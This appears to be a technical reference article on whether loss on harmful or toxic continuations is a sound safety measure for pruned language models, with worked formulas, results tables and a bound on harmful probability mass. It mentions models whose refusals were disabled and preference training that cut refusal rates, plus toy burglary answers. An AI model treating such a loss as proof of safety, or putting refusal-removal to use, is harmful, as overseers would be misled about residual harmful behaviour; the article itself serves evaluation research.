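# Loss on harmful continuations as a measure of safety in pruned language models

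## What does the loss on a harmful continuation measure?

Harmful-continuation loss is a score of how improbable a harmful answer is under a language model. An evaluator computes it by running a harmful request and a prewritten harmful answer through the model. The less probable the answer, the higher the loss. Whether a higher loss after pruning (removing part of the model) indicates a safer model depends on what the score measures.

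*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. The model assigns a probability to every possible next word. In the book's example, the context "So long and thanks for" gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. Strictly speaking, the model predicts tokens, which are words or pieces of words, though English tokens are mostly whole words. The numbers inside the network that turn a context into these probabilities are its parameters, chiefly its weights, and training sets their values. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters.

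To produce text, software picks one token from the distribution, adds it to the context, and repeats. The same weights can produce different text depending on how the software picks. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so in the example it would write "all" every time. Random sampling would write "the" about one time in three. A temperature setting sharpens or flattens the distribution before the pick. In another version of the example, Jurafsky and Martin show that a temperature of 0.1 raises the top word's probability from 0.44 to 0.95. The text a user supplies at the start is the prompt, and whatever follows it is a continuation, whether the model wrote it or an evaluator supplied it.

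### Pruning and refusal

Pruning means setting some of a trained model's weights, or larger parts of the model, to zero, usually to reduce the memory and computation it needs. The simplest method for this purpose, magnitude pruning, zeroes every weight whose size falls below a threshold. Wanda multiplies the size of each weight by the typical strength of the signal arriving at it, and zeroes the weights with the lowest products. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) applies both methods to small open-weight models. *Prune, Update and Trim* (2026) explains that other methods remove whole rows and columns of weights, attention heads or layers, because scattered zeros do not reliably make a model faster.

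Researchers routinely evaluate pruned models using perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a given text. On ordinary text, lower is better. For example, in *QK-Wanda*, Ilin and Richtárik (2026) pruned only the query and key weights, two groups of weights in a model's attention layers. When 80% of those weights were removed from Llama 2 70B, perplexity on the WikiText-2 collection was 20.3% lower with their method than with Wanda.

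Targeted pruning aims instead to remove a particular behaviour. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) searched for weights that support harmful answers but matter little for ordinary tasks. Working mainly on three open-weight models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, they zeroed roughly 0.0005% to 0.001% of the weights. They then had the original and pruned models answer harmful requests under several attacks. An automatic judge, a classifier that scores answers for harmfulness, gave the pruned models much lower scores.

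Developers already train models to refuse such requests. *PsychoSafe* (2026) defines a refusal as a response that declines to comply with the request. Refusals can be hard to recognise, because a response may be worded as a refusal but still provide what the user asked for, or be worded as compliance but not provide it. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, therefore labelled each answer by what it provided, regardless of its wording. They sent 200 harmful prompts to each of 16 models, and the models complied 21% of the time, 17% fully and 4% in part.

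Whether a model behaves harmfully, in this sense, depends on what it writes when people use it, not on what it has learned. The pruned models of Orgad and colleagues could still recognise harmful requests and explain the risks, and nobody would call that harmful.

### Computing the loss

Harmful-continuation loss is the same prediction loss normally used to evaluate pruned models, but it is computed on harmful text, and a higher loss is considered better.

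Call the prompt $x$ and the fixed harmful continuation $y$, made up of $T$ tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$. The evaluator may have written $y$, or taken it from another model, or obtained it from the same model with its safeguards bypassed. All that matters for the calculation is that $y$ does not change between one measurement and the next. The probability of the whole continuation is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one given the prompt and the tokens of $y$ that come before it:

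$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Products of many small numbers are awkward to handle, so one takes the negative logarithm, which turns the product into a sum:

$$-\log p(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} -\log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

This sum is the total loss. A token with probability 1 adds nothing to it, and the less probable a token is, the more it adds. Total loss grows with the length of the text, so the usual figure is the average, the total divided by $T$. Perplexity is the exponential of that average. *Token Buncher* (2025), a paper on protecting models against harmful fine-tuning, uses this formula for the perplexity of an answer to a query. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a perplexity of $k$ corresponds to the uncertainty of a choice among $k$ equally likely options.

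The condition $y_{<t}$ in these formulas means that the model predicts each token from the prompt and the evaluator's preceding tokens. At the third token, for example, it is given the evaluator's first two, even if it would never have generated them itself. Jurafsky and Martin introduce this method, called teacher forcing, as part of training, where the software always supplies the true preceding tokens and discards the model's own predictions. It also works for evaluation. The software joins the prompt to the fixed answer and runs them through the network together in one forward pass, as *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) describes. Measuring the loss takes little compute because it requires no generated text and no judge, and the result doesn't depend on random sampling.

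The loss should include only the tokens of $y$, since the prompt is the user's text. In the widely used Transformers software, the evaluator marks the context tokens with a special label so that the loss calculation skips them (see Hugging Face's *Perplexity of fixed-length models*). Including the prompt would dilute changes in the loss on the answer. For example, if a four-token answer follows a twelve-token prompt and only the answer becomes less probable, the average loss over all sixteen tokens rises by a quarter as much as the average over the answer alone.

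The evaluator computes the loss with the original weights and again with the pruned ones, usually over a set of prompts and answers, and compares the two. Pruning does not change the tokenizer, so this comparison avoids the difficulty Jurafsky and Martin warn of in comparing perplexities between models that split text into tokens differently.

### A four-token example

Suppose the prompt asks how to break into a neighbour's house, and the fixed harmful answer is "Wait until they leave", with one token per word. The probabilities below are invented, and each token is half as likely in the pruned model as in the unpruned one. Losses use natural logarithms, so they are in nats.

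| Token | Probability before | Loss before | Probability after | Loss after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.25 | 1.39 |
| until | 0.25 | 1.39 | 0.125 | 2.08 |
| they | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.25 | 1.39 |
| leave | 0.125 | 2.08 | 0.0625 | 2.77 |
| Whole answer | 1/128 | 4.85 | 1/2048 | 7.62 |

Before pruning, the average loss is 4.85 divided by 4, or 1.21, and the perplexity is 3.36, slightly above the perplexity of a choice among three equally likely tokens. After pruning, the average loss is 1.91 and the perplexity is 6.73. Halving every probability adds 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) to the average loss and doubles the perplexity. The whole answer becomes 16 times less likely because the probability of each of its four tokens is halved.

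That last figure depends heavily on length. With the same change per token, an answer of 200 tokens becomes $2^{200}$ times less likely, a factor with 61 digits. But at a perplexity of 3.36, the original model already gives a particular 200-token text a probability of about one in $10^{105}$, so in practice sampling would never produce it. Making that exact text rarer therefore prevents nothing by itself. The fixed answer is useful only as a stand-in for all the other harmful answers the model might give.

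### From a supplied text to a written one

*Refusal Is Not Robustness* (Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues, 2026) uses separate notation for three parts of a safety evaluation. The first is the probability $p(y \mid x)$ that the model assigns to a particular text $y$ given a request $x$. The second is the text $\hat{y}$ that the model generates under a greedy or random decoding procedure. The third is a judge's verdict $J(x, \hat{y})$, which is 1 for harmful and 0 for safe; the average verdict over many requests is the attack success rate. Harmful-continuation loss measures only the probability of a supplied harmful text, while harmful behaviour is in the text the model generates. The question is therefore when a change in that probability gives information about what the pruned model will write.

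The loss and the model's own responses should be somewhat related, since both depend on the same next-token probabilities. But the loss uses only the probabilities of the tokens in the supplied continuation. The probabilities at each position add up to one, so when the supplied token becomes less likely, other tokens become more likely, and the loss does not show which ones. In the example, the probability taken from "Wait" could have gone to the first word of a refusal or to the first word of a different burglary plan. Kapoor and colleagues point out that even a model that refuses can still assign considerable probability to harmful alternatives.

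Experiments on model editing, a technique related to pruning, show that a teacher-forced score can be a poor guide to what a model writes. Editing changes a model so that it gives a new answer to a factual question. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested edited versions of Llama-3-8b both with teacher forcing, where the model is fed the correct answer's tokens as it goes along, and in free generation, where it continues from its own output. The score in both cases was the share of tokens that matched the target. When the prompt included task instructions, as a realistic one might, the score for an editing method based on fine-tuning dropped from 0.937 under teacher forcing to 0.800 in free generation. For another method, GRACE, it dropped from 0.412 to 0.036. The scores drop because one mistake leads to the next in free generation, whereas teacher forcing supplies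 the correct token after each mistake.

Where the text ended mattered even more. Yang and colleagues at first cut the model's output to the length of the fixed answer. With bare questions as prompts, a judge accepted every answer from the fine-tuned model. The judge accepted only 20% when they let the model continue until it stopped on its own, because correct answers were followed by repetition or false statements.

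None of these experiments measured loss (the first comparison counted matching tokens, and the second used a judge). The editors wanted the model to produce the target text, and teacher-forced scores overstated how well it would do so. An evaluator of a pruned model worries instead that the model will assign low probability to the supplied text but still write other harmful text. The editing results do not show that this happens, but they make it unsafe to assume that a score on supplied text carries over to free generation.

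## Does a higher loss on toxic text mean less toxic output?

One reason to measure loss is that it takes much less computation than generating text and classifying it. To find out how often language models write toxic text, *Whispering Experts* (Suau, Delobelle and colleagues, 2024) generated 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each of 5,000 prompts. That is up to 2.5 million tokens per model, each needing its own step through the network, and a classifier then had to score 125,000 continuations. Computing the loss on 5,000 fixed texts takes 5,000 forward passes.

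The loss also avoids the noise that sampling and judges introduce. In *Pruning Unsafe Tickets*, Si, Li and colleagues (2026) sampled three answers to each harmful request and found that 22.8% of an unpruned Mistral-7B's answers were unsafe, with a 95% confidence interval from 18.0% to 27.8%. An improvement of two or three points would be hard to detect with an interval that wide. For a given model, the loss varies only with the choice of texts. Judges can also disagree badly. In *Where Does Toxicity Live?* (Beniwal and Singh, 2026), one classifier flagged 2.2% of a small Llama model's outputs and another flagged 37.8%.

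The loss can change even when the written answers don't. Suppose a model starts its reply to a harmful request with "I" (as in "I can't help") with probability 0.7 and with "Sure" with probability 0.2, and pruning lowers the probability of "Sure" to 0.1. Under greedy decoding the model refuses both before and after, so a judge sees no difference, but the loss on the token "Sure" rises by 0.69. Sampling can also miss changes in rare harms. If pruning reduces a model's compliance from once in 10,000 tries to once in 20,000, an evaluator who samples 100 answers will almost certainly see no harmful ones either time. The difference would still matter to a developer whose model answers millions of requests a day.

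Loss on toxic text is a useful safety measure only if it changes with the toxicity of what the model writes. In *Circuit Breaking*, Li, Davies and Nadeau (2023) measured both in several altered versions of GPT-2 Small. This is an old workshop paper, and the model is tiny by present standards and was not trained to refuse anything, so the results are weak evidence about current models. However, the paper's table allows a direct comparison of the two measures.

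### A behaviour defined by its loss

Li and colleagues define a behaviour as a distribution of texts $D$ on which a model $M$ has a loss below a chosen threshold $K$, or $L(M, D) < K$. Removing the behaviour means producing a new model $M^*$ with $L(M^*, D) > K$. $M^*$ must also do no worse than $M$ on any behaviour $D'$ that shares no texts with $D$.

Under this definition, a model has lost its toxic behaviour once its loss on toxic text is high enough. But a model might predict accurately how an abusive forum post continues and never write one, for instance because its developers trained it not to. Whether the definition captures toxic output therefore has to be tested, and the paper provides some evidence by also scoring what the models wrote.

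### Cutting connections in GPT-2

GPT-2 Small contains 144 attention heads, which move information between tokens, and 12 feed-forward blocks, which process each token separately. With the input and output, that makes 158 components. Each component receives the sum of the outputs of the components before it, and Li and colleagues treat each term in that sum as a separate connection, for a total of 11,611.

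Cutting the connection from component A to component B means that B computes its output as if A had produced either zero or its average value. Every other component still receives A's real output. This is similar to pruning, since part of the model stops contributing, but it sets no weight to zero. A weight in B acts on the sum of everything B receives, so zeroing it would also block B's other inputs.

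To decide what to cut, the researchers gave every connection a number between 0 (cut) and 1 (intact), with values in between for partial cuts. Together these numbers form a mask. They started all of them at 1 and adjusted them by gradient descent to minimise

$$L_{\text{ordinary}} - \alpha L_{\text{toxic}} + \lambda R$$

The first term is the loss on 10,000 samples of ordinary web text. The second is the loss on posts from 4chan's Politically Incorrect board that an automatic scorer had rated above 0.9 for toxicity. This term is subtracted, so a higher toxic loss improves the total, and $\alpha$ sets by how much. The last term, $R$, is a penalty meant to keep the number of cuts small, and its weight $\lambda$ grew during training. At the end, the researchers rounded each number to 0 or 1. One search replaced cut inputs with zero, used $\alpha = 0.2$ and ended with 12 cuts. Another replaced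 them with averages, used $\alpha = 0.15$ and ended with 84 cuts.

Li and colleagues compared these models with three made by fine-tuning, which changes the weights through further training. Gradient ascent trains the model to have a high loss on toxic posts. Joint fine-tuning does the same while keeping the loss on ordinary text low. Task arithmetic trains a copy of the model to predict toxic posts better, then subtracts the resulting change in weights from the original model's weights.

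### Six versions of one model

The table below gives the paper's results. Toxic loss is the average loss on toxic posts held out from training. It is similar to harmful-continuation loss, except that no harmful request precedes the posts. To measure output toxicity, the researchers prompted each model with toxic text and scored its completion from 0 to 1 with a classifier called Detoxify. The filtered loss covers only posts on which the original model had a loss below 5, and the filtered toxicity covers only prompts for which the original model's completion scored above 0.9.

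| Model | Toxic loss | Output toxicity | Toxic loss, filtered | Output toxicity, filtered | Ordinary loss | Ordinary loss after toxic text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.954 | 0.453 | 4.435 | 0.944 | 4.264 | 4.617 |
| 84 connections cut | 4.895 | 0.280 | 4.470 | 0.441 | 4.180 | 4.515 |
| 12 connections cut | 5.027 | 0.328 | 4.486 | 0.567 | 4.280 | 4.623 |
| Task arithmetic | 5.357 | 0.351 | 4.827 | 0.631 | 4.427 | 4.731 |
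| Joint fine-tuning | 11.817 | 0.009 | 13.020 | 0.008 | 4.240 | 7.402 |
| Gradient ascent | 21.339 | 0.015 | 20.980 | 0.013 | 15.287 | 18.415 |

Toxic loss is most misleading for the model with 84 cuts. This model assigned toxic posts a slightly higher probability than the original did (a loss of 4.895 against 4.954), yet the toxicity of its output fell from 0.453 to 0.280. Judged by toxic loss alone, the intervention failed. Task arithmetic raised the toxic loss more than the 12 cuts did (5.357 against 5.027) but left the output slightly more toxic (0.351 against 0.328). The paper states that the model with 12 cuts beats task arithmetic on every measure of efficacy, but both toxic-loss columns contradict this.

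The definition of removal gives equally odd results. Li and colleagues do not set a value of $K$ for this experiment. With $K = 5$, the value they use to filter posts, the 12 cuts would narrowly count as removing the behaviour and the 84 cuts would not, although the model with 84 cuts writes less toxic text.

Large increases in loss on toxic text came with much less toxic output. Joint fine-tuning raised the loss on toxic posts to 11.8, and output toxicity fell to 0.009. A model that gave equal probability to all 50,257 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary would have a loss of 10.8, so the fine-tuned model predicted toxic posts worse than uniform guessing would. Its loss on ordinary text following toxic text also rose, from 4.6 to 7.4, so some of the drop in toxicity may come from lost fluency.

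A rank correlation summarises how well the two measures agree. It is 1 if ordering the models by higher loss gives the same order as lower output toxicity, and −1 if it gives the reverse. With $n$ models and a difference $d$ between each model's two ranks, the formula is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum d^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}$$

The paper does not report a correlation between loss on toxic text and toxic output. The Spearman correlation, calculated for this reference from the unfiltered columns, is 0.54 across all six models ($\sum d^2 = 16$) but −0.4 across the four whose toxic loss is below 5.4 ($\sum d^2 = 14$). The positive correlation therefore depends on the two models with enormous losses.

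With only four models, chance could easily produce this correlation, since nine of the 24 possible orderings would give −0.4 or lower. The filtered columns give 0.71 for all six models and 0.2 for the four. But the filter favours agreement, because it picks posts that the original model predicted well, and almost any altered model will look worse on those. The table does not establish that a higher loss goes with more toxic output, but it also gives no support for reading anything into small differences in toxic loss.

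### Why the two measures might disagree

One reason is that the loss averages over every token of a post, and many of those tokens are harmless. *IF-GUIDE* (2025), which traces toxic output to training documents, notes that most of a long document is often benign even when part of it is toxic. Forum posts that score above 0.9 presumably have a larger share of toxic tokens, but they also contain punctuation and common words such as "the".

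If an intervention makes the only insult in a hypothetical 40-token post ten times less likely, the post's total loss rises by 2.30 and its average loss per token by 0.058. The 0.058 increase is about the size of the gap between the original model and the one with 84 cuts. If each of the other 39 tokens also becomes 6% more likely, the average hardly changes, even though a model writing its own text would use the insult a tenth as often at that point in the post.

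Something like this may have happened with the 84 cuts. The loss on ordinary web text also fell, from 4.264 to 4.180, more than the loss on toxic posts did. The model had become a slightly better predictor in general, which the search favored because ordinary loss is the first term in its formula. Subtracting ordinary loss from toxic loss gives a gap of 0.690 for the original and 0.715 for the model with 84 cuts, so toxic posts did become slightly less likely relative to ordinary text. This correction does not help with task arithmetic, however, which has the widest gap of the four models with modest losses, at 0.930, but the most toxic output after the original's.

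The two measures also use different texts. Loss was measured on forum posts written by people, whereas Detoxify scored only what the models wrote. The original model's perplexity on the posts is about 142, so it would practically never generate any of them. Teacher forcing also puts a post's earlier insults into the context, which makes later insults easier to predict. A model that had become less likely to start insulting people could therefore still predict the rest of an abusive post well from its opening.

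Measurement error could also explain part of the pattern. The table gives no margins of error, the losses of the four closest models differ by less than half a nat, and Detoxify's scores are sometimes wrong. Li and colleagues report only averages, which are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

### Later studies

Suau and colleagues provide a larger comparison, but their models weren't pruned either. They looked for neurons whose activity distinguishes toxic sentences from harmless ones and turned down each neuron's activity in proportion to how well it distinguished them. They then measured perplexity on toxic Wikipedia comments and, separately, how often a model wrote at least one toxic continuation in 25 tries. The "after" perplexities below are the starting values plus the increases they report.

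| Model | Perplexity on toxic comments, before and after | Increase | Toxicity of output, before and after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 196 → 260 | 1.3× | 0.382 → 0.289 | 1.3× |
| Falcon-7B | 171 → 312 | 1.8× | 0.382 → 0.180 | 2.1× |
| Falcon-40B | 152 → 294 | 1.9× | 0.395 → 0.243 | 1.6× |
| MPT-7B | 197 → 398 | 2.0× | 0.333 → 0.187 | 1.8× |
| MPT-30B | 185 → 330 | 1.8× | 0.392 → 0.240 | 1.6× |
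| Llama-2 7B | 57 → 3,853 | 68× | 0.379 → 0.218 | 1.7× |
| Mistral-7B | 168 → 299 | 1.8× | 0.380 → 0.173 | 2.2× |

In all seven models, toxic comments became less likely and toxic output became rarer. This is better evidence for the loss than anything in the GPT-2 table. But the size of one change only weakly predicts the size of the other. Perplexity rose 68-fold in Llama-2 and less than twofold in Mistral-7B, yet toxic output fell more in Mistral-7B. The rank correlation between the two changes across the seven models, again calculated for this reference, is 0.29.

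Before the intervention, Llama-2's perplexity on these comments was at most about a third of the other models'. Some of the comments may have been in its training data, in which case the intervention may partly have disrupted memorised text. The intervention also made Llama-2 less fluent. Human annotators found its continuations less coherent after the intervention than before in 50% of comparisons, and more coherent in 7%. The comments came from the same collection that Suau and colleagues had used to find the neurons, which probably helped raise the perplexities.

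They also tried setting the chosen neurons to zero, which is a form of pruning. In MPT-7B, zeroing relatively few neurons reduced toxic output slightly, but zeroing more than about 2,000 raised both toxicity and perplexity on ordinary text. They report perplexity on toxic comments only for the gentler method, so we can't compare toxic output with perplexity on toxic text in the zeroing experiment.

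Several pruning studies have the same gap, in that they judge pruned models by what they write and not by their loss on harmful text. In *Dissecting Language Models* (Pochinkov and Schoots, 2024), removing 6.5% of the attention neurons in GPT2-Large cut the share of toxic outputs from 3.5% to 0.3%, while perplexity on ordinary text rose only from 18.0 to 18.5. The paper reports perplexity on code for models pruned to remove coding ability, but it doesn't report loss on toxic text. *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs* (2025) plots the toxicity of generated text against the share of the model removed, and warns that low scores after heavy pruning may reflect damage to the model's language ability. Orgad and colleagues used the loss on harmful answers to choose which weights to prune, then evaluated the pruned models on the text they generated.

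Si and colleagues report both the loss and the safety of the output for pruned models. They removed about 3% of the weights of Mistral-7B, choosing parts of the network that were more active during unsafe answers than during safe ones. In their best version, the share of unsafe answers fell from 22.8% to 1.17%. They also compared the loss on each token before and after pruning. The loss barely changed on the harmful requests, which they take as a sign that the model still understood them. The loss on unsafe answers rose substantially at the first token and at particular words such as "nitroglycerin". The loss on refusals fell, and the share of harmful requests that the model refused rose from 55.7% to 93.2%.

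Here a higher loss on unsafe answers did accompany fewer of them in the output, in a far more capable model than GPT-2 and after actual pruning. But this is a single before-and-after comparison, and it is not independent, because the search that produced this version compared candidate prunings partly by their loss on unsafe answers. Some of the rise in loss may come from that selection. A simpler version of the method that did not use the loss reduced unsafe answers almost as far, to 1.67%. A cruder version that pruned the same share of weights in a single pass reduced them only to 11.2%. Ranking all three versions by their loss on the same unsafe answers would test whether the measure can be used to distinguish good prunings from mediocre ones.

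## Why can one harmful answer become unlikely while harmful behaviour remains?

A harmful request has far more harmful answers than any test set can hold. Someone who asks how to break into a neighbour's house could be told "Wait until they leave", but also "Wait till they've gone", "Try the back door", or any of a vast number of longer replies. Call the set of all harmful answers to a prompt $H$. When a model samples its answer, the probability that the answer is harmful is a sum over this set:

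$$P(H \mid x) = \sum_{y \in H} p(y \mid x)$$

This sum is the harmful probability mass. Kapoor and colleagues define it the same way, using a judge to decide which continuations belong to $H$ and limiting their length. In practice the sum has too many terms to compute. In *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025) computed it for a very small case. They gave DistilGPT2, a small model, the prompt "This man is a", allowed at most two more tokens, and counted an output as bad if it contained a word from a list of mostly swear words. Even this took about 50,000 passes through the network, because the second token's probabilities depend on the first. Allowing a third token would take about 2.5 billion passes.

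No term in the sum is negative, so $P(H \mid x)$ is at least as large as $p(y \mid x)$ for any single harmful answer $y$. If a model gives one usable set of burglary instructions a probability of 0.05, it will write something harmful at least one time in 20. But a low probability for one answer does not keep the rest of the sum low. Suppose that 1,000 harmful wordings have a probability of 0.0001 each, for a total of 0.1, and that pruning lowers the probability of the tested wording to 0.00000001. The total loss on that wording rises by 9.2 nats, which looks like a large improvement. The other 999 wordings still add up to 0.0999, so the model still gives a harmful answer about one time in ten.

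To show that the total probability of harmful answers is small, an evaluator needs to know how much probability the safe answers have. If a handful of complete refusals have a combined probability of 0.95, all harmful answers together have at most 0.05. Each refusal must include the token that ends the answer, because a model can start with a refusal and then comply.

### Competition among wordings

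This problem came up in multiple-choice testing before anyone applied it to safety. In *Surface Form Competition*, Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) studied what happens when a model picks the option it assigns the highest probability. One of their questions is what a person should use to submerge himself in water, and the only sensible option is "Whirlpool bath". A model assigns much more probability to "Bathtub", which isn't on the list, and this leaves less for "Whirlpool bath". A wrong option such as "Puddle" can then score higher. In another example, GPT-3 ranks "USA" above "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, but ranks "Canada" higher if the first option is spelled "U.S. of A."

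Holtzman and colleagues correct for this by dividing an option's probability given the question by its probability after a short neutral phrase, such as "the answer is:". Comparing the loss before and after pruning makes a similar correction, because it compares a rare wording only with itself. But it can't show whether the competing wordings also became less likely.

*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) shows that unlisted wordings cannot have changed a model's choice if the total probability of everything outside the listed options is smaller than the gap in probability between the top two options. One-word answers can meet a condition like this, but long harmful answers fall far short of it because any single long text is extremely improbable. Practically all of the harmful probability is therefore on texts that the evaluator did not score.

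### What a sample of the model's own answers implies

An evaluator can learn more by sampling many answers from the original model, keeping the harmful ones, and measuring how much the total loss on each one rises after pruning. A simple derivation then gives a lower limit on the total probability that the pruned model assigns to harmful answers.

Write $p$ for the original model's probabilities and $q$ for the pruned model's, and leave out the prompt to keep the formulas short. Multiplying and dividing each term by $p(y)$ gives

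$$P_q(H) = \sum_{y \in H} q(y) \;\ge\; \sum_{\substack{y \in H \\ p(y)>0}} p(y)\,\frac{q(y)}{p(y)} = P_p(H)\cdot \mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{q(y)}{p(y)}\right]$$

where the average $\mathbb{E}$ is over harmful answers drawn from the original model. The first step drops any harmful answers that the original model could never write. The rise in total loss on an answer is $\Delta(y) = \log p(y) - \log q(y)$, so the ratio $q(y)/p(y)$ equals $e^{-\Delta(y)}$. Jensen's inequality states that the average of an exponential is at least the exponential of the average. With $D$ as the mean of $\Delta(y)$, it follows that

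$$P_q(H) \;\ge\; P_p(H)\, e^{-D}$$

If the original model answers harmfully with probability 0.2 and the mean rise in loss is 0.1 nats per harmful answer, the pruned model answers harmfully with probability at least 0.181. Pruning has therefore barely helped, and the evaluator can prove this without generating text from the pruned model. If the mean rise is negative, the pruned model must be more likely than the original to answer harmfully.

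If the loss rises by 0.5 nats on each of 100 tokens, $D$ is 50, and the bound guarantees only that the harmful probability is at least $4 \times 10^{-23}$. The actual probability could therefore be anywhere from almost zero to almost one.

Since $D$ is a total over the whole answer, the bound becomes useless quickly. To guarantee that at least half of the harmful mass survives, $D$ must be no more than 0.69, which is 0.0035 nats per token for a 200-token answer. The 12 cuts in GPT-2 described earlier raised the loss on toxic posts by 0.073 nats per token. Over 200 tokens that would be 14.6 nats, and the bound would guarantee less than a millionth of the original mass. Yet the average toxicity of that model's output fell by only about a quarter. (The posts were not samples from GPT-2, so this only illustrates how loose the bound is.)

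The slack in the bound has an exact form. Let $p_H$ and $q_H$ be the two models' distributions over harmful answers alone, rescaled so that each adds up to one. If both models give every harmful answer some probability, then

$$D = \log\frac{P_p(H)}{P_q(H)} + \mathrm{KL}(p_H \,\|\, q_H)$$

The first term is the fall in harmful mass on a log scale. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how different two distributions are and is never negative. Here it measures how far the pruned model has switched from some harmful answers to others. The loss can therefore rise because the model gives harmful answers less often or because it gives them in different words, and $D$ alone can't separate these two effects.

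An invented case with only two harmful answers makes this concrete:

| Answer | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|
| "Wait until they leave" | 0.19 | 0.000001 |
| "Try the back door" | 0.01 | 0.3 |
| Refusal | 0.8 | 0.699999 |
| Harmful in total | 0.2 | 0.300001 |

The mean rise in loss is large, at 11.4 nats, because 95% of the harmful answers sampled from the original model are "Wait until they leave". But the pruned model gives harmful answers more often than the original. The first term in the formula is −0.4 and the second is 11.8.

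The bound holds only if both models get the same prompts in the same format and the evaluator samples at temperature 1 without excluding unlikely tokens, because other settings change the probabilities. It applies to the pruned model only at temperature 1, so a product that uses greedy decoding may behave differently. $D$ must be an average of total losses, one per answer, with the end token included. An estimate of $D$ from a few dozen answers has sampling error, as does the estimate of $P_p(H)$.

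Pruning studies usually collect their texts differently. Orgad and colleagues, for instance, disabled refusals in a copy of each model and calculated loss on the harmful answers that the copy produced. The derivation still works for such texts if the copy replaces $p$ throughout, so that $D$ compares the pruned model with the copy.

Swapping the two models gives an upper limit on the total probability of harmful answers. If harmful answers sampled from the pruned model are on average less likely under it than under the original, then that total has fallen. But this test requires the evaluator to generate answers from the pruned model and judge them, and she could then simply count the harmful ones.

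### Where the lost probability goes

When one answer becomes less likely, other answers must become more likely. The best-documented case of this causing problems comes from training, not pruning. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) studied direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers, one preferred and one dispreferred. The training objective depends on the gap between the two answers' log-probabilities, which can widen while both answers become less likely, as long as the dispreferred answer's log-probability falls faster. Razin and colleagues call a fall in the probability of the preferred answers "likelihood displacement".

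In the first experiments, models were trained on a single prompt with one-token answers. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No", averaged over runs, fell at worst from 0.85 to 0.01. After five training steps, the probability of "Yes", the opposite of the preferred answer, had risen by 0.40. By step 25, the largest increase was 0.90, for "no" in lower case with a space before it. An evaluator who measured only the probability of "No" could not have told which of these answers was becoming more likely.

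For their safety experiment, Razin and colleagues took unsafe requests from the SORRY-Bench benchmark and sampled two answers to each from the model they were about to train. They marked refusals as preferred over non-refusals. For over 70% of the requests, both answers were refusals, and a separate scoring model chose between them. Training on these pairs was meant to strengthen refusal, but Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate on the training requests fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. Rates on requests held out from training fell by similar amounts. Training had moved probability from the preferred refusals to answers that complied.

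A follow-up experiment used only training pairs in which neither answer was a refusal. The preferred answers, which complied with unsafe requests, became less likely, but the models still refused less often than before. The loss on particular harmful answers therefore rose while harmful behaviour increased, which is the closest these experiments come to the failure that matters for pruning.

Razin and colleagues explain the displacement by the geometry of the model's internal vectors. A model turns the text so far into a vector, called a hidden embedding, and compares it with a vector for each token in its vocabulary. The better the match, the more probable the token. Training a model to prefer one token over another pushes the hidden embedding along the difference between their two vectors. If the tokens are similar, much of what they share cancels out, and the remaining direction can point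 towards tokens with an unrelated or opposite meaning. For longer answers, they add up the hidden embeddings at each token of the preferred answer to get $S^+$, do the same for the dispreferred answer to get $S^-$, and compute a similarity score:

$$\mathrm{CHES} = \langle S^+, S^- \rangle - \lVert S^+ \rVert^2$$

The angle brackets denote the inner product, which is large when two vectors point the same way. The theory predicts more displacement for pairs with higher scores. This prediction was tested by training models on groups of 512 pairs taken from different points in the ranking by score. The higher a group's scores, the more probability its preferred answers lost. The number of edits separating the two answers did not predict the displacement.

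The proposed remedy is to filter the training data. Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores raised refusal rates. Adding ordinary training on the preferred answers also raised them, but by less.

Researchers haven't settled how general this explanation is. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) lists rival explanations, including limited model capacity and the effects of earlier fine-tuning. Razin and colleagues note that DPO often works well, and that for answers of ordinary length it is hard to predict what kind of text will gain probability. Pruning also works differently, since it sets weights to zero and doesn't train the model to widen the gap in probability between two answers. Razin and colleagues show that displaced probability can end up on harmful answers, but they don't estimate how often this would happen after pruning.

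Unlearning, which trains a model to forget particular material, is a closer parallel because it aims to make a given text unlikely. In *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a small Llama model to forget facts about a set of authors. On a question about which language one author writes in, the probability score of the original answer fell from 0.98 to 0.06, but the model still answered, "She mainly writes in English", the fact it was supposed to forget.

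To see whether this was typical, Li and colleagues collected alternative answers from the original model, grouped them by probability, and tracked each group during unlearning. As the target answers became less likely, the initially most probable alternatives, which were also closest in meaning to the targets, became more likely. Under plain gradient ascent, the harshest method, the probability of these alternatives later collapsed along with everything else, and the model produced strings of repeated words. *ReLearn* (2025) describes a similar effect for single tokens, where suppressing the most likely token raises the probability of the second most likely, which may be just as sensitive. When the model has only one strong candidate, the probability spreads over random tokens instead.

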